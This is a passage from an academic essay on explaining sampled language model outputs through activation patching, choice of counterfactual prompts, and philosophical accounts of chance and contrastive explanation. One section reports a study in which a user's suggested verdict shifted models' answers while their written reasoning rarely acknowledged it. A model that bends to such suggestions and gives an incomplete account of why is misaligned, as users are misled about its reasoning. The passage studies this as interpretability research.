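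Finally, a logit difference explains why one token was more likely than another, but the model may sample the less likely one. This problem didn't arise for Tan and colleagues because they used greedy decoding. With ordinary sampling, the difference can be negative, as it is for the séance and the atoms. The words that account for the difference then explain why the joke about atoms was more likely, even though the model told the one about the séance.

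## The view that the alternative is the answer to another prompt

Someone who asks why the model told the séance joke may want to know how the word "spooky" affected the answer. To find out, they need to compare the original request with "Tell me a joke", for which the séance joke had a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.3. The alternative then comes from a second run of the model on a different request, not from the other jokes that could have followed the original one.

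Tim Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, treats this kind of comparison as a "why P but Q?" question and calls the second case a "surrogate", a term from the philosopher Ylikoski. Good surrogates are hard to find in everyday life. Smith and Jones, for example, probably differ in age, diet and much else besides whether they had syphilis. Two prompts, however, can differ by a single word. Researchers can run the same network on both and record every number it computes, which provides the two histories that Lipton's Difference Condition compares.

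The recordings also allow an experiment that nobody could do on Smith and Jones. In this experiment, called activation patching, researchers copy a number from inside one run into the other and see how the output changes.

### How activation patching works

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and we want to know which parts of the network carry the identity of the landmark. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe an experiment with three runs:

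1. Run the model on the first prompt, known as the clean prompt, and save its activations. Record the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".
2. Run the model on the second, counterfactual prompt and record the same difference. Many papers call this prompt "corrupted", although there is often nothing wrong with it.
3. Run the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite the output of one chosen component with the value saved in step 1. The later layers carry on from the altered value.

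Researchers then check how far the logit difference has moved towards its clean value, and repeat step 3 for every component of interest. A component can be a whole layer or part of one, such as an attention head. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions in the text. A circuit is a set of components that together produce some behaviour.

Say the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the counterfactual prompt, and 1.5 after we copy the output of one attention head. The usual score places the third number on a scale between the other two:

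$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{counterfactual}}} = \frac{1.5 + 3}{3 + 3} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

A score of 0 means the copied value changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean preference. In this invented case, the prompt mentions only the Colosseum, but the model went from odds of 20 to 1 for "Rome" to 4.5 to 1 for "Paris".

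A high score shows that the difference between the prompts passes through a component, but that difference may have arisen much earlier. Copying everything at the last position after the final layer always gives a score of 1, because the model computes its logits from nothing else. A patch can also raise the score by doing damage. If it wiped out any preference between the two cities, it would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5, although it carried no information about the Eiffel Tower. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns about this and advises checking the two logits separately.

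The copying can also go the other way, from the counterfactual run into the clean one, to see which values disrupt the clean answer. The two directions can give different results because restoring a component's clean value generally tests whether the component is sufficient for the clean answer, while disrupting that value tests whether it is necessary. Suppose the model answers "Paris" only if two heads both carry the Eiffel Tower value. Restoring one of them on the Colosseum prompt doesn't produce "Paris", because the other still carries the Colosseum value, but disrupting either one on the Eiffel Tower prompt changes the answer. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one produces "Paris", and disrupting one leaves the answer unchanged.

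Real networks contain both arrangements. Some have backup heads, which become active when researchers disrupt the head that normally performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that counterfactual methods in general can miss a cause entirely when another cause would have been enough. Mueller adds that dependence inside a network is often not transitive, so one component can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third. A circuit diagram assembled from pairwise tests may therefore mislead.

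### How the second prompt sets the question

Even a short prompt contains several facts that a model could use. "The Colosseum is in" is written in English, names a particular landmark, and calls for a location. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that studying each of these facts requires a different second prompt. An Italian version of the sentence helps to find where the network represents the language. "The Louvre is in" does the same for the landmark. To find what makes the model give a city rather than a country, we can compare "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of".

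Heimersheim and Nanda's most detailed example is the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which many early studies of circuits used. The model should continue with "Mary". The table lists each second prompt by its names alone, since the rest of the text stays the same. The last column applies their rule that patching traces only what differs between the prompts.

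| Second prompt | What the comparison traces | What it leaves invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Which names are in the text | The pattern in which one name returns and the other is the answer |
| John and Mary … Mary | Who the recipient is, and whether that name came first or second | Which two names are in the text |
| Mary and John … Mary | Who the recipient is | Whether the recipient's name came first or second |
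| John and Mary … Alice | That one of the names returns at all | The two names in the first sentence |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | All of the above together | Which component does which job |

In the second and third rows, John replaces Mary as the recipient. His name comes first in the second row, but in the third row it comes second, as Mary's did in the original sentence. The third comparison therefore traces who the recipient is but not the position of the name.

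None of the five prompts can reveal the parts of the network that detect that a name should come next. Those parts do the same thing on every version of the sentence, so copying their values between versions changes nothing, even though the model could hardly write "Mary" without them. Similarly, if we pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of", we can find components that respond to the person, but we will miss any that make the answer a country in both cases.

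The choice of alternative prompt made a large difference when Zhang and Nanda searched a small version of GPT-2 for a circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The circuit includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the recipient's name to the output. Zhang and Nanda missed most of these heads when they changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

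Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested several published circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* and concluded that, in general, the task a circuit has to perform depends on how researchers test it, so its score partly reflects their choices. This is because overwriting a component with its value from another prompt removes only the information that differs between the prompts and keeps whatever they share. This dependence is less of a problem for contrastive explanations, since different comparisons can call for different explanations, as the drought and the missing food reserves did for the famine. But it is a problem to report "the circuit for John and Mary" without naming the comparison.

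### Noise in place of a second prompt

Early researchers sometimes used no second prompt. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then restored values saved from a run without noise to see which ones brought back the right answer. Their results suggested that models recall facts mainly in the middle layers.

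Zhang and Nanda repeated this kind of experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, and compared noise with swapping in another subject. When they restored five neighbouring layers at a time at the subject's last token, the effect had a clear peak near layer 16 under noise, but the peak was "not salient at all" under a swap. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swap.

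On some arithmetic tasks with another model, the swap gave the sharper peak. Zhang and Nanda did not call the results under noise illusory, but they suspected that noise disturbs more than the fact under study, because the network never received such input in training. Their evidence came from the name mover heads, which on ordinary sentences gave the recipient's name 58% of their attention on average. After a swap the pattern was the same with the names exchanged, but under noise the heads split their attention almost evenly, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that guide the name movers recovered the right answer fully after a swap (a score of 1.04) but only about halfway under noise (0.49).

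Noise also leaves the question vague. The Colosseum prompt has its own answer, "Rome", so we can ask why the model wrote "Paris" here and "Rome" there. The Eiffel Tower prompt with noise added has no such answer, and Zhang and Nanda had to take "Rome" from the swap to compute a logit difference. The comparison is then between a working network and a disrupted one. We think the swap is the better experiment for contrastive explanation because only the swap supplies a definite contrast.

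### Same pair of answers, two different questions

These experiments used models that were small even for their time. More recently, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) shows that the explanation can change with the prompt even when the answer and the alternative stay the same. It studies how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions. One prompt tells the model that an object is white, asks for its colour, and offers (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. The model has to work out which option is right and which letter to print.

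We can change the right answer from A to C in two ways. We can swap the letters, so that white stays first in the list but is now labelled C, or swap the contents, so that the letters stay in order and white moves to third place. The output contrast is "A here, C there" in both cases, even though only the second change moves the correct option.

Wong and colleagues first used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. They trained the probes on ordinary school science questions and then shuffled the letters. Immediately after the last option, the probes could still identify the winning option's place in the list but not its new letter. Close to the answer, they could identify the new letter but not the place. This suggests that the models select an option first and attach the letter later.

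A probe only shows that information is present, so Wong and colleagues also patched the part of the activations that the probes read. Under both kinds of swap, patching had almost no effect right after the options and a strong effect at the opening bracket before the letter. The results were less consistent when they patched at the end of each option. When they copied the whole activation into the option with the same letter, Llama's score was 0.94 if they had exchanged the letters but only 0.18 if they had exchanged the contents. Qwen's scores were 0.72 and 0.91.

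The evidence for two stages therefore comes more from the probes than from the patching. The patching score also used only the logit of the clean answer, so a patch that raised the logits of all four letters equally would have looked like a success. Wong and colleagues say that the choice of second prompt "essentially defines the task". They could not have determined from the letters A and C alone whether they were studying how a model picks an option or how it labels one.

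### One response under two prompts

All the examples so far end in a single token. When answers are long, the model writes a different text on each run, and we have no obvious way to match positions after the first few words. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, avoid this problem by holding the response fixed. They place a response the model has already written after each of two prompts and compare the next-token distributions at every position.

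Their prompts described real ethical disputes and asked the model whether the person telling the story was in the wrong. The second version added a suggestion: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." They tested Gemma-4-E4B-it and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, both of which write out their reasoning before answering. The suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy, measured against an online community's judgements, from 76.2% to 72.6%, and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%.

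The written reasoning usually didn't mention the suggestion, let alone its effect on the answer. In 500 responses to prompts with the suggestion, Im and colleagues found 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that explicitly mentioned it. They searched for keywords and checked the matches by hand, so they may have missed some.

To measure the effect on the distributions, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

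$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

For our jokes, with $p$ as the distribution for the spooky request and $q$ as the one for the plain request, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.2), or about 0.16. If a patch on the plain request reduced it to 0.12, the patch would have recovered a quarter of the difference. Unlike a logit difference, this measure doesn't require naming a foil, because it covers all the likely tokens.

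Im and colleagues then looked for where in the text the suggestion has its effect. They trained a small extra network, inserted halfway through the model, to adjust the activations under one prompt until the output distributions matched those under the other. They could then rank the adjustments by importance. Many of the most important were at the tokens of the question itself or at filler tokens, such as line breaks and indentation. In a story about a delayed flight, an adjustment at one indent that simulated removing the suggestion made Gemma more likely to write that the customer felt "unfairly" treated, and less likely to write "dismissed".

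The extra network could have found a route that the model doesn't use, so Im and colleagues tested the result by ordinary activation patching on the original model. Copying the activations at the question and filler tokens recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Copying activations at the same number of random tokens recovered between about an eighth and half as much, depending on the comparison. More than four fifths of the difference remained, though Im and colleagues call the influence at the question and filler tokens substantial. They tested only one kind of suggestion on one kind of question.

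Comparing the prompts with the response held fixed shows the prompt's influence on each token given the words before it, but leaves out its influence through those words. Suppose the suggestion makes the model more likely to open with a criticism of the author, and the criticism then leads it to a guilty verdict. Because the criticism is already in the text under both prompts, the distributions at the verdict may hardly differ, even though the suggestion led to the criticism. Letting the model write a new answer with the same random numbers would include this indirect influence, but that is a different experiment with its own assumptions.

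### What "spooky" explains

The joke table shows what a comparison between prompts can and can't explain. Erasing "spooky" lowered the log-odds of the séance joke over the atoms joke from about −0.51 to −1.95, so the word multiplies the séance joke's odds by 4.2. If a head's value from the spooky run moved the log-odds on the plain request from −1.95 to −0.87, its score would be (−0.87 + 1.95)/(−0.51 + 1.95), or 0.75, the same as in the Eiffel Tower example.

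In that example, though, the patch turned a preference for "Rome" into a preference for "Paris". Here the model prefers the atoms joke throughout, and even a perfect score of 1 would leave that joke ahead by five to three. The score measures how much of the gap between two prompts a component accounts for, whichever answer the model prefers. Anyone who reports it should also give the original logit differences.

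The bear joke is a better foil for this pair of prompts. It is twice as likely as the séance joke without "spooky" in the prompt, but the séance joke is 1.5 times as likely as the bear joke when the word is included. "Because you asked for a spooky one" is therefore a good answer to someone who asks why they got the séance joke rather than the bear joke, but not to someone who asks why they didn't get the atoms joke.

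Critics can press this further and object that a circuit found by patching explains a difference between prompts, when the question was about an output. The bottom line of the score, with B for the séance joke and A for the atoms joke, contains two subtractions:

$$(z_B - z_A)_{\text{spooky}} - (z_B - z_A)_{\text{plain}} = -0.51 + 1.95 = 1.44$$

The first subtraction, within each bracket, removes whatever favours both jokes equally, and the second removes whatever is the same on both requests. Suppose the model met the atoms joke very often in training, so some component adds 2 points to its logit with or without "spooky". This component would be the main reason the atoms joke is ahead, but it would score 0 because its value is the same in both runs. A comparison of the two jokes on a single request would include those 2 points. Heimersheim and Nanda accept much of the objection. They describe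 a positive result as evidence about the difference between the two prompts, and only for the kinds of prompts the researchers chose.

One reply is to use more prompts. To expose the component that favours the atoms joke, we could try "Tell me a joke that isn't about science", where that component may be less active. To find out what "joke" contributes, we could compare the spooky joke with a spooky story. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) used several prompts in this way to study Gemma-2 2B, which can continue a list of countries and their capitals after seeing a few examples. The paper examined what information passes from the examples to the place where the model gives its answer. The model still did well when this information was taken from a list of other countries with their correct capitals, but mostly failed when it was taken from a list whose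 pairs no longer matched. No single pair of prompts could have established that the information passed on was the relation between the words and not the words themselves.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly recommends prompts that differ in a controlled way, tests on prompts not used to find the circuit, and control patches of unrelated activations. Each new comparison tests something that the others held constant. We think this answers the complaint that patching misses what two prompts have in common, at least for factors that some other prompt can change.

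To connect the second prompt to the foil, researchers can begin with the foil and look for a prompt that produces it. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) describes a system that searches for a small, natural edit to a text that changes a classifier's answer to a chosen alternative. In one example, a model concludes from a letter that Ann's family will travel by train. To get "on foot" instead, the system changes the promise to meet them at the train station into a promise to meet them at home on foot. The foil "by car" would need a different edit. On three tasks, the main versions of the system reached the chosen answer in 91.5 to 100% of cases and changed about a sixth to a third of the words on average.

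The edited letter is a stand-in, as Jones was for Smith, except that the researchers chose it to match the foil. This reply is convincing when the model gave its most likely answer, as the classifiers of Ross and colleagues always did, because the edit then shows what would have had to be different for the foil to be the most likely answer. But the séance joke was not the most likely answer. The atoms joke was already more likely when the model told the séance joke, so no edit is needed to make it the more likely of the two.

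## The view that only the probabilities can be explained

A comparison with the atoms joke shows what favoured each joke, and a comparison with the plain request shows what "spooky" contributed. Both help to explain why the séance joke had a probability of 0.3, but neither explains why the draw then produced it. On one view, a mechanism in the network explains the 0.3, and nothing further explains why the model told the séance joke rather than the one about atoms.

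The argument for this view is that two runs on the spooky request, one ending in the séance joke and the other in the atoms joke, are identical up to the draw. Anything in the network that we cite to explain the séance joke was also there when the model told the atoms joke, so it can't have made the difference. More research on the network wouldn't help, because even a perfect understanding of every component would only let us derive the 0.3 probability. The argument treats the draw as pure chance. We discuss later the objection that a computer's random numbers follow from its seed.

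### Do unlikely outcomes have explanations?

Philosophers came to this view through an older dispute about improbable events. Carl Hempel, whose theory of scientific explanation was long the leading one, thought that explaining an event means giving premises from which we could have expected it. A probabilistic explanation must then make its outcome likely, which Sober says meant a probability above 0.5 for Hempel. By this rule we can't explain any of the model's replies to the spooky request, since even the most likely one, the atoms joke, has a probability of 0.5. For the plain request, we could explain the atoms joke, which has a probability of 0.7, but neither of the other replies.

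Richard Jeffrey and Wesley Salmon rejected the threshold, and their best-known example comes from genetics. In the simple textbook account of eye colour, two brown-eyed parents can each carry one gene variant for brown eyes and one for blue, and each passes on one of the two at random. A child has blue eyes only if it receives the blue variant from both, which has a probability of ½ × ½, or 0.25. Under Hempel's rule, we can explain why a child of this couple has brown eyes, but not why one has blue eyes. Yet the same process produces both outcomes, and once we know how it works, we seem to understand one as well as the other. According to Gijsbers, Hempel gave up the threshold in 1977 because of such cases.

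Jeffrey concluded that we explain a chance event in basically the same way whatever the outcome, by stating that the process was random and followed a certain law. We can add how probable the actual outcome was, but Jeffrey considers this only a gloss. His answer to "why?" is "by chance", which Gijsbers calls "an admission of explanatory defeat".

Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, credits the philosopher Peter Railton with identifying Hempel's mistake. Hempel wanted explanations to show that the laws of nature gave us reason to expect the event. This combines two requirements, that the event falls under a law and that the law makes it likely. Radioactive decay can meet the first without the second, because an atom may be unlikely to decay in the next minute even though exact statistical laws govern its decay. Railton thought the law mattered, not the likelihood Hempel insisted on.

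Railton's choice suits language models much better. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of less than one in a billion. Hempel's threshold would rule out explaining almost any long answer, including one in which the model wrote its most likely token at every step.

### Plain and contrastive questions about chance

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis begins his discussion of chance with a dilemma. People who believe that chance is everywhere are as willing as anyone else to explain what happens. But they hesitate to explain why a chance event took place, because it seems essential to chance that one thing happens rather than another for no reason.

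His solution is that these attitudes concern different questions. The plain question "Why did this happen?" is a request for information about an event's causal history, and chance events have causal histories too. Lewis counts one event as a cause of another if the second would have been much less probable without the first. "Why did the model tell the séance joke?" therefore has many good answers, such as that someone asked for a joke, or that the model had learned from text that contained jokes.

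A positive answer to the contrastive question cites something in the actual history that would have been missing from the history of the alternative, as the invitation from Monash would have been missing if Lewis had gone to Oxford. With a chance process, the question has no positive answer, because the same history that led to the séance joke would have led to the atoms joke if the draw had gone the other way. Similarly, Lewis says, nobody can explain why a chance event was bound to happen, because it wasn't bound to happen.

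Lewis adds that this holds "regardless of the respective probabilities of the two", which makes his claim much stronger. On the plain request, the atoms joke has a probability of 0.7 and the séance joke 0.1. If the model tells the atoms joke, many people would say it chose that joke rather than the séance joke because the atoms joke was seven times as likely. Lewis can't accept that explanation, although Hitchcock and Sober both defend accounts that allow it.

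Railton agrees with Lewis that such questions have no answer. In a passage that Gijsbers quotes, Railton writes that we must refuse them because "there is simply nothing more to be known", not because we are ignorant.

Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, argues that Lewis's distinction doesn't remove the whole difficulty. Even a chance event with a substantial explanation happens, in a sense, for no reason if its chance was fixed at some earlier time. A language model meets this condition at every token, because the softmax step settles the probabilities before the sampler draws. All the causes that Lewis would cite for the séance joke had already had their effect when its probability came out at 0.3. We think Percival is right to the extent that the answer to the plain question accounts for the joke's probability but not for the step from that probability to the joke.

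### The urn and the purple ball

Suppose 20% of the balls in an urn are green and 80% are red, and someone draws a ball at random and gets a green one. Salmon held that the contents of the urn explain why the ball was green, but not why it was green rather than red. He took such examples as evidence that some explanations have no foil.

Sober accepts both of Salmon's judgements but rejects the conclusion, because red is not the only possible foil. The urn contained no purple balls, so its contents explain why the ball was green rather than purple. Sober argues that it doesn't matter whether anyone was thinking about purple, because what comes to mind is a matter of psychology and the urn's contents give purple a probability of zero regardless. Khalifa, who requires a foil to be something a person could reasonably have expected, might allow the question only from someone who had reason to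 expect a purple ball.

Lewis could agree about the purple ball, because the urn would have had to contain one, and the history would then have been different. His denial applies only to outcomes that the same process could have produced.

In the séance joke example, the atoms joke corresponds to the red ball, and the purple ball corresponds to something the model would almost never say in reply, such as a recipe for onion soup. The question "Why did it tell the séance joke rather than give a soup recipe?" seems to have a good answer, which is that nearly all of the probability goes to jokes when someone asks for one. The word "joke" in the request is the main part of this explanation, although it played no part when we compared one joke with another.

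But the comparison with the urn isn't exact, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A real model might give the recipe a probability of one in a billion. The joke and the recipe are then both possible outcomes of one chance process, so by Lewis's rule we can't explain why we got one rather than the other. If a top-k sampler discards the tokens that would begin the recipe, the recipe's probability drops to zero and we can explain it again. We find it hard to believe that whether an explanation exists depends on a one-in-a-billion chance.

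A defender of the view can reply that the distribution explains why the recipe was so unlikely, and that we easily mistake this for an explanation of why it didn't appear. Gijsbers accepts what such a position implies about a radioactive atom with a half-life of four minutes. He says we can explain why it was almost certain to decay within three million years, but not why it did.

### Explaining a whole system

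If we give up on explaining single outcomes, we can explain many outcomes together more simply. Sober imagines drawing a ball from the urn 1000 times, putting it back each time, and getting 205 green balls and 795 red ones. To explain why each of the 205 was green rather than red, we would need a separate physical account of every draw. One simple hypothesis about the urn's contents can't explain those individual results, but it covers all 1000 draws.

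Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, take a similar approach to AI systems. They treat a system as a program $f$ that receives a prompt $x$ and a sequence of random numbers $u$, each with $n$ equally likely values, and returns an answer. The probability of an answer $y$ is the total probability of all the sequences that lead to it:

$$Q(y \mid x) = \sum_{u\,:\,f(u,x)=y} n^{-|u|}$$

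Here $|u|$ is the number of random numbers in the sequence. Suppose a single random digit decides which joke the model tells in response to the spooky request. The digits 0 to 4 give the atoms joke, 5 to 7 the séance joke, and 8 and 9 the bear joke. Three digits lead to the séance joke, each with a probability of 1/10, so $Q$ is 0.3.

Suzuki and Wang say that $Q$ completely describes the random behaviour of such a system, so explaining the system formally means explaining $Q$. This is the clearest statement of the view for language models, but it doesn't prove that a single answer has no further explanation. The formula sums over all the sequences that could have led to an answer, so it doesn't show which one occurred. That doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how the system behaves in general, but someone who asks about one answer may want to know which sequence produced it.

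Explaining the probabilities also takes more than describing them completely. The joke table lists the toy model's probabilities for both requests, but not where they came from. To explain the 0.3, we need the mechanism that produced it. Suzuki and Wang allow for this by noting that their definition could count the system's internal states as part of its output.

Their main result is a proof that no short explanation can completely determine the probabilities of a system that performs well in a complex environment. They expect this to apply to language models. If it does, even someone who wants to explain only the probabilities will have to settle for explaining some of them.

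### No statistical explanations at all

Salmon, Railton and Lewis all think that a chance event can be explained, even if some contrasts can't. But the philosopher James Woodward argues in *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation* (2025) that probabilistic theories explain probabilities and never single outcomes, however likely the outcome was. A coin's composition can explain its probability of landing heads, but that probability doesn't explain why it landed heads on a particular toss.

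Woodward judges an explanation by whether it shows what the outcome depended on, meaning how the outcome would have differed if something else had been different. Explanations of probabilities can pass this test. In quantum mechanics, the probability that a particle will cross a barrier changes with the particle's energy, and in our table, the probability of the séance joke falls to 0.1 without "spooky". An explanation of why the model told the joke seems to fail the test, because the model might or might not have told it if its probability had been 0.1 or 0.9 instead of 0.3.

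Some chance events can still be explained on this view. Woodward says that untreated syphilis explains a man's paresis because he would not have developed it without syphilis. The explanation doesn't depend on how often syphilis leads to paresis, or on whether anyone knows how often it does. But suppose something else had already given the man a 0.1 probability of paresis, and syphilis raised it to 0.35. Then we couldn't say syphilis explained the illness, because he might have developed it anyway.

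"Spooky" is in almost the same position, since it raised the probability of the séance joke from 0.1 to 0.3. By Woodward's test, the word explains the increase, but we can't say it explains the joke. Lewis could count it as a cause of the joke if a drop from 0.3 to 0.1 is enough to make the joke "very much less probable".

Woodward considers a looser test, which requires only that the event might not have happened without the cause. He objects that if an atom decays by chance in Los Angeles while the sun shines in Shanghai, it is also true that the atom might not have decayed without the sunshine. This is a good objection to the looser test but not to Lewis's, because the weather in Shanghai makes no difference to the atom's chance of decaying. Against a test based on changes in chance, Woodward replies that it identifies what the chance depends on, not what the event depends on. This reply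 seems to us to restate the disagreement more than settle it.

Woodward's treatment of the blue-eyed child is more persuasive. If we know that the child has blue eyes, we also know that each parent passed on the blue variant, and he suggests that these events explain the eye colour without the 0.25 probability. Part of the appeal of Jeffrey and Salmon's example may therefore come from knowing what must have happened rather than from the probability.

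This view is hardest to accept when there are many outcomes. If 1000 people ask for a spooky joke, the probability that between 270 and 330 of them get the séance joke is about 96%. A developer who counted 304 would probably think the model's probabilities explained the result. For Woodward, they explain only why a count in that range was so likely. He says the same about an ice cube in warm water. Physics explains why it was extremely likely to melt, but that high probability doesn't explain why it melted.

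### What would finish the explanation of the séance joke

Hempel's original rule would require an explanation of the séance joke to include further facts that raised its probability above 0.5, and the network contains no such facts. Salmon would accept a correct account of the process and its probabilities, and the same account would explain the atoms joke if the model had told that one instead.

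Railton's version, as Lewis describes it, has two parts. The first is a derivation of the event's chance from laws and particular facts. For a language model, we would derive the logits from the request and the network's weights. Suppose the logits are 1.61 for the atoms joke, 1.10 for the séance joke and 0.69 for the bear joke. Their exponentials are about 5, 3 and 2, so the séance joke has a chance of 3/10. The second part is a statement that the model told the séance joke. If it had told the atoms joke, the calculation in the first part would be the same, but we would read off a chance of 5/10 instead.

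Lewis thinks it is a mistake to look for a finished explanation, because we can have more or less of one. Railton's derivation presents one cross-section of the causal history, but an inquirer may want to know about the training data or why the company chose that temperature. Lewis also counts negative information as explanatory, such as the fact that an apparent plot was a coincidence. On this view, "It was chance" would be worth telling someone who suspected the company of promoting jokes about ghosts.

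Woodward would ask what the joke's probability of 0.3 depends on. It falls to 0.1 without the word "spooky" and to 0.24 at a temperature of 0.5, and it rises to 0.32 at a temperature of 2. An account of the network that correctly predicted such changes could fully explain the probability. To explain the joke itself, we would have to find something without which the model would not have told it, such as the request for a joke.

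## The view that a random answer can be explained by its odds

Lewis and Railton held that a chance event can have an explanation, but that nothing explains why it happened rather than another outcome of the same process. Hitchcock (1999) calls this an untenable compromise in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*. He argues that anyone who accepts explanations of chance events must also accept contrastive explanations of them. On his account, the word "spooky" can help explain why the model told the séance joke rather than the more likely joke about atoms. Sober also thinks chance outcomes can have contrastive explanations, but only when the fact was more likely than the foil.

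Gijsbers discusses four of Hitchcock's examples. In one, Lewis has an invitation to Monash but none to Uppsala, and he never travels without one. The invitation seems to explain why he went to Monash rather than Uppsala, although he might also have stayed in Princeton. In another, a photon passes through a polarising filter, which surprises an observer who thought the filter was at right angles to the photon's polarisation and would certainly block it. In fact the two were almost aligned, so the photon was much more likely to pass than to be absorbed.

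Gijsbers replies that if we take for granted that Lewis went to one of the two universities, the invitation determines which one, and chance plays no part. He says the filter's angle explains why the photon could pass and was likely to, but not why it did.

Even if Hitchcock is right about both cases, they don't help much with the séance joke, because in neither did the less likely of two possible outcomes occur. Lewis had no chance of going to Uppsala, and the photon did what it was most likely to do. It didn't occur in the other two examples either. They compare separate cases, such as Jones with syphilis and Smith without it, and in both examples the foil had no chance of happening.

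### When a factor is relevant

Hitchcock's general account does cover the séance joke. On this account, someone who asks "why E rather than A?" takes it for granted that one of the two happened. A factor X is relevant to the question if, given that E or A happened, X changes the probability of E. Leaving the background assumptions unstated, we can write the test, as Sober presents it, like this:

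$$\Pr(E \mid X \text{ and } (E \text{ or } A)) \neq \Pr(E \mid E \text{ or } A)$$

On the plain request, the model tells the séance joke with probability 0.1 and the atoms joke with probability 0.7. If we know that it told one of these two, the probability that it told the séance joke is 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. We will call this the séance joke's share. On the spooky request, this share rises to 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. The word "spooky" is therefore relevant to why the model told the séance joke rather than the atoms joke, even though the atoms joke was still more likely.

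Strictly, the right-hand side of the test is an average over requests with and without the word. If half of all requests include "spooky", the séance joke's average share is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so we should compare 0.375 with 0.25. The result is the same, because the share with the word differs from the average whenever it differs from the share without the word.

Any change in probability passes the test, so a factor can pass even if it makes the outcome less likely. Suppose the model answers the spooky request with the atoms joke. "Spooky" lowered that joke's share from 0.875 to 0.625, so under this test the word is relevant to why the model told it rather than the séance joke. But "because you asked for a spooky one" would be an absurd explanation for a joke about atoms. Gijsbers describes a similar dispute about a plant that survives being sprayed with defoliant. Nancy Cartwright argued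 that the plant survives despite the spray, so the spray can't explain its survival. Paul Humphreys thought an explanation could mention such a counteracting cause, as long as it also mentioned a cause that helped.

Sober objects that relevance isn't enough for explanation. If we consider only E and A, anything that changes the probability of one also changes the probability of the other, so every factor relevant to "why E rather than A?" is also relevant to "why A rather than E?" An explanation, he says, must cite something that distinguishes E from A, beyond the fact that E happened and A didn't. This is a fair criticism of the test as it stands, but we could meet it by requiring X to raise the probability of E, since no factor can raise both probabilities when only E and A are considered.

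Sober also asks why we should ignore every outcome except E and A. We can ask why Sutton robbed banks rather than candy stores without assuming that he had no other options. Ignoring the other outcomes can change the result, as it does with the jokes. Suppose the model tells the bear joke. Its probability among all three jokes is 0.2 with or without "spooky" in the request. But if we consider only the bear and the séance, the word lowers the bear's share from 0.67 to 0.40. We side with Hitchcock on this point, at least for language models. The odds between two tokens don't depend on the logits of the others, so we can ignore the rest of the vocabulary when the question is about those two.

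### A stricter condition

Sober's own proposal, which he calls CON, combines a causal requirement with a probabilistic one. X explains why E happened rather than A if and only if X adequately describes events or processes that caused E and also caused A not to happen, and X gives E a higher probability than A:

$$\Pr\nolimits_X(E) > \Pr\nolimits_X(A)$$

Sober's argument for the inequality starts with a fair coin that lands heads. The coin's fairness doesn't explain why it landed heads rather than tails, because a fair coin favours neither side. A bias towards tails wouldn't explain it either. Now suppose you would otherwise have tossed a coin biased towards tails. Choosing the fair coin raised the probability of heads, but Sober says that choice still doesn't explain why the coin landed heads rather than tails. "Spooky" is an even weaker explanation of the séance joke, because that joke remained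 less likely than the atoms joke.

The inequality isn't enough for an explanation. A person with untreated syphilis is more likely to avoid paresis than to get it, but syphilis doesn't help anyone avoid paresis, so it can't explain why a particular patient avoided it. For the same reason, "spooky" can't explain why the model told the atoms joke.

The table applies both accounts to every pair of jokes for the spooky request. The second column gives the share for the joke the model told, first without "spooky" in the request and then with it. In the last column, X is the whole mechanism, meaning the network's computation on the request and the draw that follows.

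| Question | Share without and with "spooky" | Is "spooky" relevant? | Does the mechanism meet CON? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Séance rather than atoms | 0.13, 0.38 | Yes | No |
| Atoms rather than séance | 0.88, 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| Séance rather than bear | 0.33, 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Bear rather than séance | 0.67, 0.40 | Yes | No |
| Atoms rather than bear | 0.78, 0.71 | Yes | Yes |
| Bear rather than atoms | 0.22, 0.29 | Yes | No |

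The word is relevant under Hitchcock's test whichever joke of a pair the model told, but under CON the mechanism can explain only the more likely one.

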